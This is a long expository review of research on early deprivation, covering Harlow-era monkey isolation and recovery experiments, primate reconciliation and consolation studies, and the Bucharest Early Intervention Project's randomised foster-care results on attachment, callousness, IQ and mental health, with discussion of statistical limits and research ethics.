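A monkey raised alone that does not approach others may not recognise what they are doing, or it may recognise it and be afraid. Gene Sackett, who worked with Harlow, tested this by raising eight infants alone for their first nine months and projecting pictures into their cages (*Science*, 1966). Some pictures showed monkeys threatening, playing, exploring or mating, some showed infant monkeys, and others, for comparison, showed things such as a sunset. The infants explored, played and vocalised most when they saw threatening monkeys or other infants. From about 80 to 120 days of age, the threat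 pictures also made them rock, huddle and withdraw, and they seldom chose those pictures when they could turn them on by touching a lever.

No monkey had ever threatened these infants, so they cannot have learned their fear from being attacked. The fear also started at a particular age, although the pictures had not changed, which suggests that it depended on maturation. It is less clear how much the infants understood. A threatening rhesus monkey stares with its mouth open, and staring eyes might alarm an infant that doesn't know an attack could follow.

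Monkeys seem to need company while growing up to understand another monkey's signals well enough to act on them. In 1967, Robert Miller, William Caul and Arthur Mirsky gave pairs of monkeys a task they had to solve together. One monkey saw a signal that a shock was coming but could not stop it. The other had a lever that would prevent the shock for both, but could see only the first monkey's face, on a television screen. Pairs of wild-born monkeys did well because the watcher learned to press the lever when the other looked afraid. Monkeys raised in isolation did badly in both roles. They did not use the other monkey's expression when watching, and even wild-born watchers could not use the expressions they made as senders.

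Only a handful of monkeys took part, and they were well past infancy. The result is still among the most relevant to empathy, because the watcher had to respond to another animal's fear of something the watcher could not see. An isolate may have shared the fear it saw in the other monkey's face but been unable to interpret it and connect it to the lever, so the result does not show that the isolates felt nothing. The isolates' failure as senders is easier to explain. Infant monkeys in laboratory cages rarely make facial expressions, even when they live with their mothers, so expressions probably become regular and readable later, as young monkeys interact with each other.

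### Mothers who had no mother

Females raised in isolation grew up with no interest in mating, or actively resisted it. The laboratory also put fifteen males and fifteen females that had lost their mothers at birth on an island at the Madison zoo for a summer, and nobody saw a normal mating. The experimenters eventually made about half of the isolated females pregnant by force, using a device that held them still.

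Harlow and Suomi's 1970 article reports that at least two-thirds of the females that had spent six to nine months in total isolation were bad mothers. Some ignored their infants' cries, which would make a normal mother pick the infant up at once. Others pressed the infant's face against the floor or bit through its skull. Surviving infants kept trying for weeks to reach their mothers' breasts, even though the mothers pushed them away. From about the fourth month, mothers whose infants had managed to get hold of them punished the infants less than normal mothers do and let them nurse more.

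The mothers who had come to accept a first infant were adequate or good mothers to the next one. Most of those who had abused or ignored the first infant throughout its first six months were also dangerous to later ones. Harlow and Suomi concluded that the infants had acted as therapists. Lorenz's turkey hen suggests a similar reading, in which the infant's touch triggers an existing readiness to mother. But nobody assigned persistent infants to some mothers and passive infants to others, so the females who softened may have been less damaged from the start and would then have done well with a second infant anyway. The change in each of these mothers over the months is better evidence of the infant's effect than the comparison between good and bad mothers, and it probably does reflect what the infant did. The change did not extend to males, towards whom the same females still behaved abnormally.

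### Infants with only each other

Suomi and colleagues reared infant monkeys without mothers but in constant company of their own age, as a few groups of children have grown up. They then separated the monkeys for four days at a time, twenty times in all. At each separation the infants first called out and ran about, and then huddled and rocked. Infants react the same way to losing a mother, so these monkeys had evidently become attached to each other. They recovered quickly when reunited.

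The repeated separations also held back their development. Normal nine-month-old monkeys play a lot and cling very little, but these monkeys still clung and sucked their fingers or toes at least as much as they had at three months.

Peer rearing does far less harm than isolation. McKinney and colleagues wrote that every rearing method in use except isolation could produce socially normal monkeys, although it might affect the speed or manner of their development. But in a later experiment at a US government laboratory, researchers randomly assigned 231 newborns to be raised by their own mothers, with a group of peers, or with a cloth surrogate and a daily period of play. The infants raised without their mothers had worse health later in life, even after they had moved into normal social groups. So age-mates can give an infant someone to be attached to and learn from, but they do not replace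 everything a mother provides, and a frightened infant probably can't do much to calm another.

### Younger monkeys as therapists

Until 1971, the damage from long isolation looked permanent. Researchers had tried showing the isolates slides of other monkeys, introducing them gradually to the test room, and giving them shocks for failing to approach, but none of this had worked well. Playing with normal monkeys of the same age had helped only a little. Harlow and Suomi thought this was because the age-mates had offered plenty of complicated social behaviour but had attacked the isolates instead of holding them.

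A companion that offered only comfort was also not enough. Harlow and Suomi gave heated cloth surrogates to four monkeys that had spent six months in isolation. Within days the monkeys were clinging to the surrogates and rocking and huddling less. When the experimenters housed them in pairs, they began to play and explore almost at once. Their play was clumsy, though, and had not improved much after six months, because they were calm enough to interact but had nobody to learn from.

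Harlow and Suomi therefore looked for a companion that would cling without attacking and whose social behaviour was still becoming more complex. They chose normal infants about three months old, which they called therapists. After six months of total isolation, four males met four female therapists, which had grown up with cloth surrogates and two hours of daily play with each other. For the first month, each isolate spent two hours a day, three days a week, with one therapist. The experimenters then gradually replaced these meetings with playroom sessions for two isolates and two therapists.

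The isolates at first huddled in a corner, and the therapists clung to them. Within a week in the cages, the isolates were clinging back. The therapists were also learning to play and tried to get the isolates to join in. The isolates were playing in the cages within two weeks and in the larger, less familiar playroom within a month. By the sixth month, their rocking and repetitive movements had fallen to the therapists' level. At one year old, the isolates explored, moved about and played almost as often as the therapists did.

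Young male rhesus monkeys wrestle, roll and pretend to bite, while young females mostly chase each other with little contact. The therapists played only in the female way, but by the last playroom sessions the isolated males were playing mostly in the male way, which they cannot have copied from the therapists. They could have worked it out between themselves, since the playroom held two isolates at a time, but neither had a competent male to imitate. Company brought out rough play without giving the males an example to copy, as one would expect if company acted as a trigger.

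In 1975, Melinda Novak and Harlow reported that monkeys isolated for twelve months, whose condition had seemed hopeless, also developed much of the normal range of social behaviour with younger companions. The experimenters first let them get used to seeing the younger monkeys. Age-mates had almost destroyed monkeys with the same history in the earlier test, so the choice of companions evidently made a very large difference.

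### Lost or never expressed

These recoveries show that six or twelve months alone does not destroy a monkey's ability to play or form ties. They do not establish that the ability was fully formed all along and hidden by fear, because a monkey that learned to play during those six months, later than usual but otherwise in the ordinary way, would also appear to recover.

Some behaviours recovered faster than others. Clinging came back within days, even with a cloth object, so the isolates were probably ready to cling and lacked only something safe to hold. More complicated play took weeks or months and needed a partner who was also learning it. Harlow and Suomi thought that the isolates acquired much, but not all, of their social behaviour by imitation.

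Some evidence supports the view that fear kept the monkeys from showing behaviour they were capable of. McKinney and colleagues describe a pilot study of four monkeys that had spent their first year in partial isolation and had also had other frightening experiences. At two and a half years old, the monkeys began receiving a daily dose of chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic drug. Within four to eight weeks, they huddled, clasped themselves and mouthed their own bodies significantly less, and some occasionally played or explored another monkey. The drug cannot have taught them anything, but McKinney and colleagues could not tell whether it had worked by making the monkeys less afraid of each other or in some other way.

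The evidence from adults is more discouraging. Strongin and colleagues housed an eleven-year-old female with a three-month-old infant for twenty weeks. She had spent her first nine months in total isolation and most of her life since then caged alone. Social acts rose from less than 1 per cent of her recorded behaviour in the first four weeks to almost 17 per cent in the last four. She slept next to the infant, groomed it a little and sometimes let it nurse, and she behaved in much the same way with an unfamiliar infant. But she slapped and bit herself as often at the end as at the start.

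When Strongin and colleagues moved her into a run with six other adult isolates, she showed no social behaviour for two weeks and was still avoiding the others months later. It was a harsh test, because the other isolates were aggressive and no better than she was at making contact. Her new skills apparently applied only to small, harmless animals. It is also unclear how much of her condition came from nine months in a chamber and how much from the decade of living alone that followed.

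Other adults did somewhat better or no better. A fifteen-year-old male raised in partial isolation learned to interact with an infant over seven months, but he kept hurting himself. Missakian (1972), in *Effects of adult social experience on patterns of reproductive activity*, introduced three severely disturbed males to a group of monkeys, and two of them then injured themselves and paced less.

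Early treatment works better than late treatment, but that alone does not prove a sensitive period. An isolate that has lived alone for ten years has also had ten years to practise biting itself, and it may get less help from other monkeys. Brandt and Mitchell (1973), in *Pairing preadolescents with infants (Macaca mulatta)*, found that older monkeys directed less social behaviour at infants from isolation than at normal infants. An infant that behaves oddly gets less of the attention that might have helped it recover, so its deficit can grow after the deprivation has ended.

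### Peacemaking and comfort

Isolation experiments compare having company with having none, so they show little about whether the kind of company matters. In 1993, Frans de Waal and Denise Johanowicz tested whether it does by housing young rhesus monkeys with young stumptail macaques for five months. Rhesus monkeys are quarrelsome and seldom make up after a fight. Stumptails are more tolerant and make up often. They sit close to the opponent, groom it, or perform a ritual in which one monkey holds the other's hindquarters.

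The rhesus monkeys gradually came to reconcile about three times as often as rhesus monkeys housed only with their own kind. They kept doing so among themselves after the stumptails had left, so they were not merely responding to friendlier partners. They made peace with the usual rhesus gestures and did not adopt the stumptails' ritual.

This is some of the best evidence among primates that an animal's companions can affect how it treats others, as well as whether it develops normally. The monkeys seem to have become more inclined to make peace, but they did it with their own species' gestures. De Waal and Johanowicz could not show that the monkeys had taken up a norm. The monkeys may have learned that making up ends a fight and lets everyone go back to feeding, which they could do without thinking that anybody ought to make up.

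Clay and de Waal (2013) studied concern for others in bonobos, close relatives of chimpanzees, at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Many of the young were orphans, and others had grown up with their mothers. They recorded what happened after a bonobo lost a fight or had a tantrum. Bonobos raised by their mothers were more likely than the orphans to touch or hug the distressed one. They also calmed down faster when they were upset themselves, and individuals who recovered well from their own distress tended to console others.

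The link between the two is plausible, because an animal that gets too upset by another's screaming may stay away from the screamer. An infant usually learns to calm down with its mother's help, so an orphan could still feel concern for others but console them less. But this was not a controlled experiment. Hunters had typically killed the orphans' mothers, and the young had then gone through capture and transport, so they had suffered threat as well as deprivation. Sanctuary staff had also given them substitute human mothers and plenty of playmates. In these conditions, the orphans still consoled others, but less often.

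### What else the chamber took away

Raising a young monkey alone in a steel box deprives it of much more than company. McKinney and colleagues list four explanations that Sackett had collected for the damage. The senses may waste away from disuse, as sight can when the eyes form a poor image. Parts of the nervous system that need some input to mature may never mature. The infant may miss the chance to learn how its perceptions and movements fit together. Or the harm may come from the shock of leaving a bare chamber for a busy room. Only the last explanation had been tested directly. Experimenters let some infants get used to the test room during their isolation, and those infants were about as socially incompetent as the rest.

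Isolated infants started rocking and clasping themselves before they were a month old, long before anyone took them out of their cages. This is also evidence against the shock of leaving isolation as the main explanation. That shock may still explain the collapse of the three-month isolates, which recovered soon afterwards.

Lack of movement probably explains some of the odd behaviour. In 1975, William Mason and Gershon Berkson gave some infant monkeys an artificial cloth mother that stood still and others one that moved around the cage. Habitual rocking was common among those with the still mother and absent among those with the moving one. An orphan who rocks may therefore have been carried too little, and rocking alone is weak evidence about the child's interest in people.

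The social deficits are harder to explain by a lack of things to see and do. Monkeys in partial isolation could see and hear other monkeys all day but still became badly disturbed. They could not touch another animal, or do something to it and have it react. This fits the treatment results, in which slides of monkeys helped little and a living infant that clung and played helped a great deal.

Close confinement can do harm of its own. The laboratory also used a narrow steel trough with sloping sides, which it called the vertical chamber. Four infants spent six weeks in these chambers, starting at 45 days old. Eight months later, they still showed almost no social behaviour, despite regular playroom sessions with other monkeys. Three months in the larger isolation chamber, starting at birth, had caused only temporary problems. If only the lack of company mattered, the shorter confinement should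 have done less harm, unless six weeks of age is an especially bad time to lose company.

### Small groups, other species and the ethics

Most of these experiments used about four animals per condition. Such small groups are less of a problem when the effect is very large. If isolation made no difference, the chance that four isolates would all score lower than four normal monkeys is 1 in 70, because there are 70 ways to divide eight monkeys into two groups of four and only one puts the lowest four together. But the monkeys met in pairs, so one monkey's behaviour influenced another's. Treating each pair as a single case leaves two pairs against two, and the chance rises to 1 in 6. The effect of isolation is secure because many experiments found it, but finer claims, such as the proportion of isolated females who become bad mothers, are much less secure.

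The experiment in which four males recovered with younger therapists had no untreated control group. Harlow and Suomi instead compared the males with isolates from earlier experiments. Because those isolates had never recovered in a similar way, the therapy is still the most likely explanation for the males' recovery. The experiment ended when they were about a year old, so it doesn't show how they would have behaved as mates or fathers.

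Rhesus monkeys may also be a poor guide to other species. Strongin and colleagues cite work in which rhesus and pigtail macaques, which are close relatives, behaved differently after leaving isolation. Isolated chimpanzees, however, behaved much like isolated rhesus monkeys. A species' relatedness to humans therefore does not reliably predict whether its reactions will resemble a child's. McKinney and colleagues noted that total isolation has hardly any human counterpart apart from a few cases of drastic neglect, and they warned against calling the monkeys autistic, schizophrenic or depressed. They thought partial isolation more closely matched the limited and repetitive company that some children get.

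Their caution weakens the ethical case for the harshest experiments, because the animals suffered in conditions that few children have experienced. Critics objected to the whole approach, and the American Anti-Vivisection Society's *Maternal Deprivation Report* is one of a series of critiques of animal models in psychology. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, a review of primate research, describes the extreme methods, including total isolation and forced mating, as controversial and most likely impermissible. John Gluck, who helped study the adult female in New Mexico, later wrote about Harlow in a 1997 paper that Popular Science describes as covering history, biography and ethics.

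Harlow's defenders can point out that his results helped discredit the belief that a mother matters mainly as a source of food, and that children in institutions stood to gain from this. The argument is strongest for the surrogate experiments and for the therapy, which helped isolated infants recover. It is much weaker for the vertical chamber, which the laboratory developed to produce severe disturbance faster. Whatever the benefits, the more closely a monkey's need for its mother resembles a child's, the more the experiments can teach us about children and the harder they are to justify.

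## The randomised trial in Bucharest

In April 2001 three American researchers, Charles Zeanah, Nathan Fox and Charles Nelson, began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, a study of young children living in institutions in the city. Romania had tens of thousands of children in institutions at the time and hardly any foster care. The researchers drew lots to decide which children would go to live with foster families, and followed both groups into adulthood. They completed the age-16 follow-up in October 2018, according to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*.

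The trial assigned children by lottery, so a baby's appeal could not affect the assignment. This addresses the main objection to Goldfarb's work, that agencies may have found families sooner for the more appealing babies.

### How the trial worked

*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) describes the trial's design and pools nearly twenty years of its results. The researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with medical conditions, such as genetic syndromes or signs of fetal alcohol syndrome, that severely compromised their development. The other 136 were between about 6 and 31 months old and averaged about 22 months. Their parents had abandoned them at birth or soon after. The researchers wrote each child's number on a slip of paper, put siblings on the same slip, and drew the slips from a hat. They assigned 68 children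 to foster care and 68 to "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution. The two groups were alike at the start in age, mental development, height, weight and head circumference.

There was almost no foster care, so the researchers created it. They advertised, screened applicants and chose 56 families. Social workers visited the families and regularly consulted clinicians in the United States. They encouraged the foster parents to commit to the child as parents would, and helped them understand odd behaviour in light of the child's life on the ward. The project supported the families until the children were 54 months old, when the Romanian government took over.

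The researchers tested the children at 30, 42 and 54 months, and again at 8, 12 and 16 to 18 years. They also recruited 72 children of similar age from Bucharest clinics who had always lived with their parents. These children show what is typical in the city, but they were not randomly assigned to their homes. They may have had better care before birth, for example, and far fewer of them were Roma. Comparing them with the institutionalised children therefore measures the harm done by institutions with less certainty than comparing the two randomised groups measures the benefit of foster care.

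### What intention-to-treat compares

After the draw, Romanian officials made every decision about where a child lived. The researchers had a policy of not interfering, and they kept no child in an institution for the sake of the study. Some children in both groups went back to their biological parents. Others in the care-as-usual group were adopted in Romania or moved to the foster homes that the government was opening. Most of the care-as-usual children stayed in institutions until they were about five, but by the age of 18 all but 13 had gone to a family. By the last round, 37 of the 65 foster children whom the researchers followed up no longer lived with their original foster family. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, a study of learning in the same children, reports that at about age 12, children in the trial had spent between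 4 and 100 per cent of their lives in institutions.

The main analyses are intention-to-treat, meaning they compare children by the group the researchers randomly assigned them to, whatever happened afterwards. Officials and relatives chose which care-as-usual children left the institutions, and they may have chosen the easier ones. Grouping the children by where they actually lived would therefore have lost the benefit of randomisation.

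The price is that the two groups become more alike over time. Suppose that spending all of childhood in a family rather than an institution adds 20 points to some score, and that every year counts equally. If the foster group spends 90 per cent of childhood in families and the care-as-usual group spends 50 per cent, the expected difference between the groups is

20 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 8 points

The intention-to-treat estimate would then be 8 points when the full effect was 20, which is why Niu, Buzzell and colleagues (2024) call it conservative in *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*.

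As children assigned to institutional care move into families, the estimated benefit of foster care shrinks, but other errors can inflate it. Foster parents filled in many of the questionnaires for one group and institutional staff many of those for the other, and foster parents may describe a child more kindly. The moves also change what the trial compares. At 30 months it mostly compares children in families with children in institutions, but by age 16 it compares children who got a family early with children who mostly got one later.

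### The ethics of drawing lots

The usual justification for a randomised trial, that nobody knows which treatment is better, is hard to apply here. Bowlby had told the World Health Organization fifty years earlier that institutions harm young children, and the researchers expected foster care to help. By this argument, they left 68 toddlers in institutions they believed were harmful in order to measure the harm.

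The first defence of the trial is that, without it, very few of the 136 children could have gone to foster families, because there were very few foster families. The trial gave 68 of them a place and took nothing away from the other 68, who could leave whenever Romanian officials found somewhere for them to go. The earlier evidence was also weak. Sixty years of studies had compared children who had not been randomly assigned, and a government with tens of thousands of children in institutions could reasonably ask whether foster care would work there and be affordable. In 2009 the bioethicist Franklin Miller described such a trial as a "demonstration project", which fits one whose main purpose is to convince policymakers.

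This defence is weaker for the later years. Once the early results favoured foster care, the case for finding families for the remaining children grew stronger. Non-interference is easier to defend as a rule against keeping children in institutions than as a reason not to help them leave. Consent was also awkward, because the children were too young to give it and the child protection officials who signed for them belonged to the same system that ran the institutions. Review boards at three American universities and the local child protection commissions approved the study.

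The most convincing argument for the trial is that it didn't make any child's prospects worse. But whether the researchers owed the care-as-usual children more still depends on how far a researcher's duties extend beyond doing no harm.

### Attachment on the wards

Before randomisation, the researchers filmed the children in the Strange Situation. Staff named each child's favourite caregiver, and when a child had none, the researchers used somebody who worked with the child regularly. The two coders did not know which children came from institutions, and all the adults wore street clothes so that uniforms would not reveal this. *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania* (Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues, 2005) reports the results for 95 institutionalised children and 50 children living with their parents. All were at least 12 months old and had a mental age of at least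 11 months, so they should have been capable of attachment.

Of the children living with their parents, 74 per cent were secure and 22 per cent disorganised. Of the institutionalised children, 19 per cent were secure and 65 per cent disorganised, and coders could not classify most of the rest.

These figures understate how unusual the institutionalised children were. The coders noticed that many of them barely showed the behaviour the categories describe, so they also rated how fully an attachment had formed, from 1 (no attachment behaviour) to 5 (a clear pattern of any of the standard kinds). Every child living with parents got a 5. The table shows the ratings for the institutionalised children.

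| How fully attachment had formed | Secure | Avoidant | Disorganised | Unclassifiable | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no attachment behaviour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2: some differentiation between adults | 7 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 24 |
| 3: a preference, passively expressed | 7 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 29 |
| 4: attachment with marked oddities | 3 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 30 |
| 5: a clear pattern | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

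Fourteen of the 18 "secure" children had a rating of 3 or less. Zeanah and colleagues tentatively suggest that only ratings of 4 and 5 indicate a tie to a particular person. By that standard, 33 of the 95 children had such a tie and 62 did not. Nearly all of the 33 were disorganised. Oddly, the children with weaker ties were more likely to be classified as secure. A child who hardly minds whether the caregiver stays or goes will probably not freeze or veer away when she returns, and so may look calm.

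The researchers created the rating scale for this sample, so they had no outside evidence that it measured what they intended, although the two coders agreed closely. Still, it is hard to dismiss the finding that about one child in ten showed no attachment behaviour towards the adult whom the staff considered the best candidate. Bowlby and Ainsworth had expected infants to attach to whatever caregiver they had, even a cruel one.

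This is less surprising given that each caregiver typically looked after about twelve children. Still, the quality of care a child received from the favourite caregiver predicted how fully an attachment had formed, even after allowing for the child's mental development, social competence and the amount of interaction. The researchers filmed each pair for an hour and a half, and coders rated how sensitive or detached the caregiver was, for example whether she looked at the child while feeding or washing it and how quickly she responded to crying. The children whose attachment nobody could classify had received the poorest care. Caregivers were not assigned at random, however, so appealing babies may have drawn better care.

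An earlier study in one large Bucharest institution is less open to that objection. On one unit, the institution had cut the number of staff who looked after each child in a week from 17 to 4, and the children there had fewer signs of both attachment disorders than children on an ordinary unit. More staff per child may not be enough. Zeanah and colleagues cite a study of Greek institutions with one caregiver for every four to six infants, where 24 per cent of the infants were securely attached and 66 per cent had disorganised attachment, nearly the same as in Bucharest.

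### Attachment in foster families

Attachment was missing or stunted in most of these children, but they had hardly had anyone to become attached to. Foster care gave half of them the chance to form an attachment. Smyke, Zeanah and colleagues tested both groups again at 42 months in *Placement in Foster Care Enhances Quality of Attachment Among Young Institutionalized Children* (2010). *The Effects of Psychosocial Deprivation on Attachment* (Fox, Nelson and Zeanah, 2017) reports that 49.2 per cent of the foster group were securely attached, against 17.5 per cent of the care-as-usual group.

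Because the researchers chose by lot which children moved to families, this is very good evidence that the move caused the change. The children had already lived through much of the period in which infants ordinarily form their first attachments, and many had not formed one. About half of those who moved still became securely attached to a new adult within one to three years, so the capacity had evidently survived. Zeanah and colleagues also mention diary studies in which young American foster children began to show attachment behaviour towards new foster parents within days, although these early ties were fragile. If something similar happened in Bucharest, the children were probably almost ready to form attachments when they moved, as the isolated monkeys were ready to cling.

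The other half of the foster group had not become securely attached, and the trial can't establish why. Some had been with their families for only about a year. Others may have been less responsive to care, or may have had less skilled foster parents. Even among Bucharest toddlers raised in ordinary families, about a quarter were insecure or disorganised.

Children who entered foster care before 24 months of age were more likely to be securely attached at 42 months than children who entered later. Fox and colleagues take this as evidence that recovery depends on timing and that earlier is better. Placing children early is hard to fault as practical advice, but the finding is weaker evidence for a sensitive period, because children who moved later had also been deprived for longer and had spent less time in their new family when they were tested. A child who moved at 12 months had spent 30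 months in a family by then, while a child who moved at 30 months had spent only 12. Either difference could make the later child less secure, even if there were no sensitive period. The researchers also did not randomise age at placement, which depended largely on how old the child was when the study began. All the foster children had moved by 33 months, so the trial did not test what a family can do for a child placed at five.

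Fox and colleagues report that children who were more secure at 42 months had better social skills at 8, steadier IQ scores up to 12 and better overall functioning at 12. At 54 months, girls in foster care had less anxiety and depression than girls in care as usual, and their greater security at 42 months statistically accounted for the difference. These links are correlations, because although foster care made children more secure, the trial did not randomise security itself. A sturdier child might have become both more secure and better at making friends.

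### Withdrawn and indiscriminate children

The two attachment disorders responded differently to foster care. The researchers measured both by interviewing the caregiver. Five questions, such as whether the child went to a preferred adult for comfort, covered reactive attachment disorder. Three others, such as whether the child would go off with a stranger, covered disinhibited social engagement. Each answer scored 0, 1 or 2.

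Before random assignment, institutionalised children averaged 1.92 out of 10 for signs of reactive attachment disorder, compared with 0.26 for children living with their parents. For disinhibited behaviour, the averages were 2.17 and 1.39 out of 6. This gap was smaller partly because many toddlers in ordinary families are friendly to strangers too.

Children with more signs of reactive attachment disorder had less fully formed attachments in the Strange Situation and received poorer care. Disinhibited behaviour had no clear relation to either attachment or quality of care. Seeking comfort from one adult and being wary of other adults are apparently separate abilities, and a child can gain the first without the second.

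Signs of reactive attachment disorder fell quickly in foster care. At 42 and 54 months, the foster children had no more of them than children who had never lived in an institution, although a difference had reappeared by the age of eight. Children who moved before 24 months did no better on this measure than children who moved later. Foster care reduced disinhibited behaviour less, and foster children showed more of it than children raised by their parents at every age from 30 months to eight years. Earlier placement seemed to help with this behaviour at some ages but not at others.

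Parents and nurses may mistake friendliness for a disorder, so the researchers also tested directly how the children behaved with a stranger when they were 54 months old. With the caregiver's prior agreement, an unfamiliar woman came to the door and asked the child to leave with her. Care-as-usual children were more likely to go than children living with their parents, and foster children fell in between. Children whose attachment had been disorganised before random assignment were also more likely to go.

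Both effects were still present at 12, and *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* follows them to ages 16 to 18. Across all rounds, foster children had fewer signs of reactive attachment disorder than the care-as-usual group, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and fewer signs of disinhibited social engagement, by about 0.35. The gap in reactive attachment disorder narrowed in adolescence but remained significant, while the gap in disinhibited behaviour stayed about the same. Each round compares children only with others tested at the same age, so the gap could have narrowed because the care-as-usual children caught up, not because the foster children relapsed. By adolescence most of the care-as-usual group had families too, which would explain the catching up if joining a family relieves reactive attachment disorder at any age.

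Of the motives this trial measured, the wish to be comforted by a particular person looks most like one that company triggers. It was absent or faint on the ward and appeared in most children once they had someone to comfort them. The earlier reduction in staff from 17 to 4 suggests why wariness of strangers might recover more slowly. A toddler who meets a new nurse every few hours has no reason to distinguish familiar people from strangers, and may gain by charming whoever comes in. That could be a learned habit, which a good family would not automatically undo. But the trial doesn't rule out damage from disuse, which would look much the same in a four-year-old.

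### Callousness at twelve

The trial provides less evidence about concern for others. When the children were about 12¾ years old, the researchers measured callous-unemotional traits in 95 of them and in 50 children who had never lived in an institution. A typical questionnaire for these traits, which Kumsta et al. (2012) describe in a study of Romanian adoptees, has 24 items scored from 0 to 3, for a maximum score of 72.

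*High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) found that children who had lived in institutions scored higher on callous-unemotional traits than those who had not. Foster care reduced boys' scores, but average scores for boys and girls together did not differ significantly between the children randomised to foster care and those randomised to usual care.

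The effect is much larger when researchers count only the children above a cut-off for high callousness. Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, report that care-as-usual children were 7.20 times more likely than foster children to exceed it. "Times more likely" can mean a ratio of risks or a ratio of odds, and the two can differ widely. In the attachment results at 42 months, for example, the share of secure children was 2.8 times as high in the foster group (49.2% divided by 17.5%), but the odds of being secure were 4.6 times as high.

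Either way, the figure must be based on few children, because only 47 in care as usual and 48 in foster care took part. If, for illustration, two foster children passed the cut-off, an odds ratio of about 7 would require about 11 care-as-usual children to pass it, and a risk ratio of about 7 would require about 14. With 2 and 11 children, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 1.5 to 34. If one more foster child passed the cut-off, the odds ratio would fall to about 4.6.

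The unimpressive difference in average scores is the safer guide to how much foster care affected callousness overall, because a cut-off discards most of the information in the scores and makes the result depend on a few children near the line. However, foster care may have prevented severe callousness without changing ordinary differences, and the cut-off would then show an effect that is hard to see in the averages.

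The sex difference calls for similar caution. Showing that foster care helped boys more than girls requires a test of the difference between the two effects. A significant effect in boys and a non-significant one in girls is not enough. Splitting the 95 children by sex and by group also leaves only about two dozen in each cell. Girls usually score lower on these questionnaires, so there is less to reduce. Elsewhere in the trial the advantage went to girls, as with anxiety and depression at 54 months.

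Earlier in the trial, coders had rated how caregivers treated the children, including their warmth and their response to distress, meaning how quickly they reacted when a child cried and whether they soothed the child suitably. Humphreys and colleagues found that response to distress statistically accounted for the effect of foster care on boys' callousness, but warmth did not. Fox and colleagues add that more responsive care was associated with secure attachment, which in turn was associated with lower callousness.

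One possible explanation is that children learn how to respond to others' distress by being comforted themselves. This would fit the sanctuary bonobos, since orphans consoled others less than those raised by their mothers did. But the researchers randomised only foster care, not how adults responded to a child's distress. Adults may more readily comfort a boy who cries in a way they understand and settles when held, and such a boy might have grown up less callous anyway.

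A high score can also have more than one cause. Pasalich and colleagues distinguish children whose low emotion seems to be partly inherited from children who feel a great deal but have learned to switch their feelings off after abuse or neglect. The link between maltreatment and callous traits is stronger in anxious children, which fits a learned defence. If some of the Bucharest children had shut down in this way, the questionnaire would have recorded them as lacking concern that they felt but didn't show. The same uncertainty applies to the monkeys that would not play.

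### IQ at eighteen

The foster care was meant to improve relationships and included no teaching programme, but it also raised the children's IQ. In *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022) tested 95 of the original children at about 18. The foster group had an average IQ of 73.5, compared with 64.6 in the care-as-usual group. The estimated effect was 9.0 points, with a standard error of 4.0 and a plausible range of about 1 to 17 points. When the researchers adjusted for the children's development before random assignment, the effect was 7.3 points and only just statistically significant.

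Many scores were so low that the researchers used a test designed for children up to 16 rather than the adult version. Five participants were too impaired to take it. The statistical model treated their scores as somewhere below the bottom of the scale, which avoids the bias of leaving them out.

Among the sub-scores, verbal comprehension and processing speed improved most clearly, by about 11 and 8 points. Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds, also rose by about 8 points, but this just missed statistical significance. Perceptual reasoning, which involves puzzles with patterns and shapes, rose by about 6 points, and that could easily have been chance. Verbal comprehension may have benefited most because a foster parent talks to a child all day.

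Most interventions that raise young children's IQ produce gains that fade, but the gain in this trial lasted almost 14 years after the project stopped supporting the families. It may have lasted because the care continued. Children who stayed with their original foster family throughout had the highest scores, although officials or foster parents might also have been more likely to move children with lower IQs.

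Foster care closed less than a third of the IQ gap with children who had never lived in an institution, who averaged 94.8. Part of that gap probably has causes other than the institutions, such as care before birth. The rest may reflect the almost two years, on average, that the foster children had already spent in an institution. Among foster children, IQ at 18 was about 0.8 points lower for each month later they were placed, although this estimate is imprecise.

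Humphreys and colleagues also examined why foster care helped. The quality of early caregiving accounted for 49 per cent of the effect on IQ, and attachment security at 42 months accounted for 71 per cent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because better care produced more security, so the two overlap. Height, weight, head size, motor development and stress-hormone reactions did not account for the effect. This is some evidence against the idea that better food in foster homes explained most of the gain, because if it had, physical growth should have accounted for much of the effect. The evidence is not decisive, because foster families supplied food, toys and conversation together and the researchers did not randomise them separately.

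### Mental health, irritability and everyday functioning

*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* combined 7,088 scores from the assessment rounds between 30 months and 18 years. The scores came from 130 young people, about 55 each, so the estimates have the precision of a small trial that measured each participant many times. To put different tests on one scale, the researchers converted each score into standard deviations from the average of all the children tested at the same age.

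| Outcome, all ages pooled | Foster care minus care as usual, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of reactive attachment disorder | −0.61 | −0.81 to −0.39 |
| Signs of disinhibited social engagement | −0.35 | −0.56 to −0.15 |
| Internalising problems (anxiety, low mood) | −0.22 | −0.42 to −0.03 |
| Externalising problems (aggression, rule-breaking) | −0.15 | −0.32 to 0.05 |
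| Attention deficit and hyperactivity | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.15 |
| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Physical growth | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| Brain activity (relative alpha power) | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 |

Negative numbers favour foster care for the five kinds of psychological problem, and positive numbers favour it for the other three outcomes. Relative alpha power, the share of the brain's electrical activity within a certain range of frequencies, was low in the children on the wards.

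The order of the effects is what one would expect if institutions harm children largely by leaving them without a caregiver. Reactive attachment disorder, which is almost by definition a result of that lack, responded most to having a caregiver. Problems that are also common among children from ordinary homes, such as hyperactivity, responded least. But this method cannot show whether any individual child improved, because a child can keep the same score relative to others while the whole group gets better or worse.

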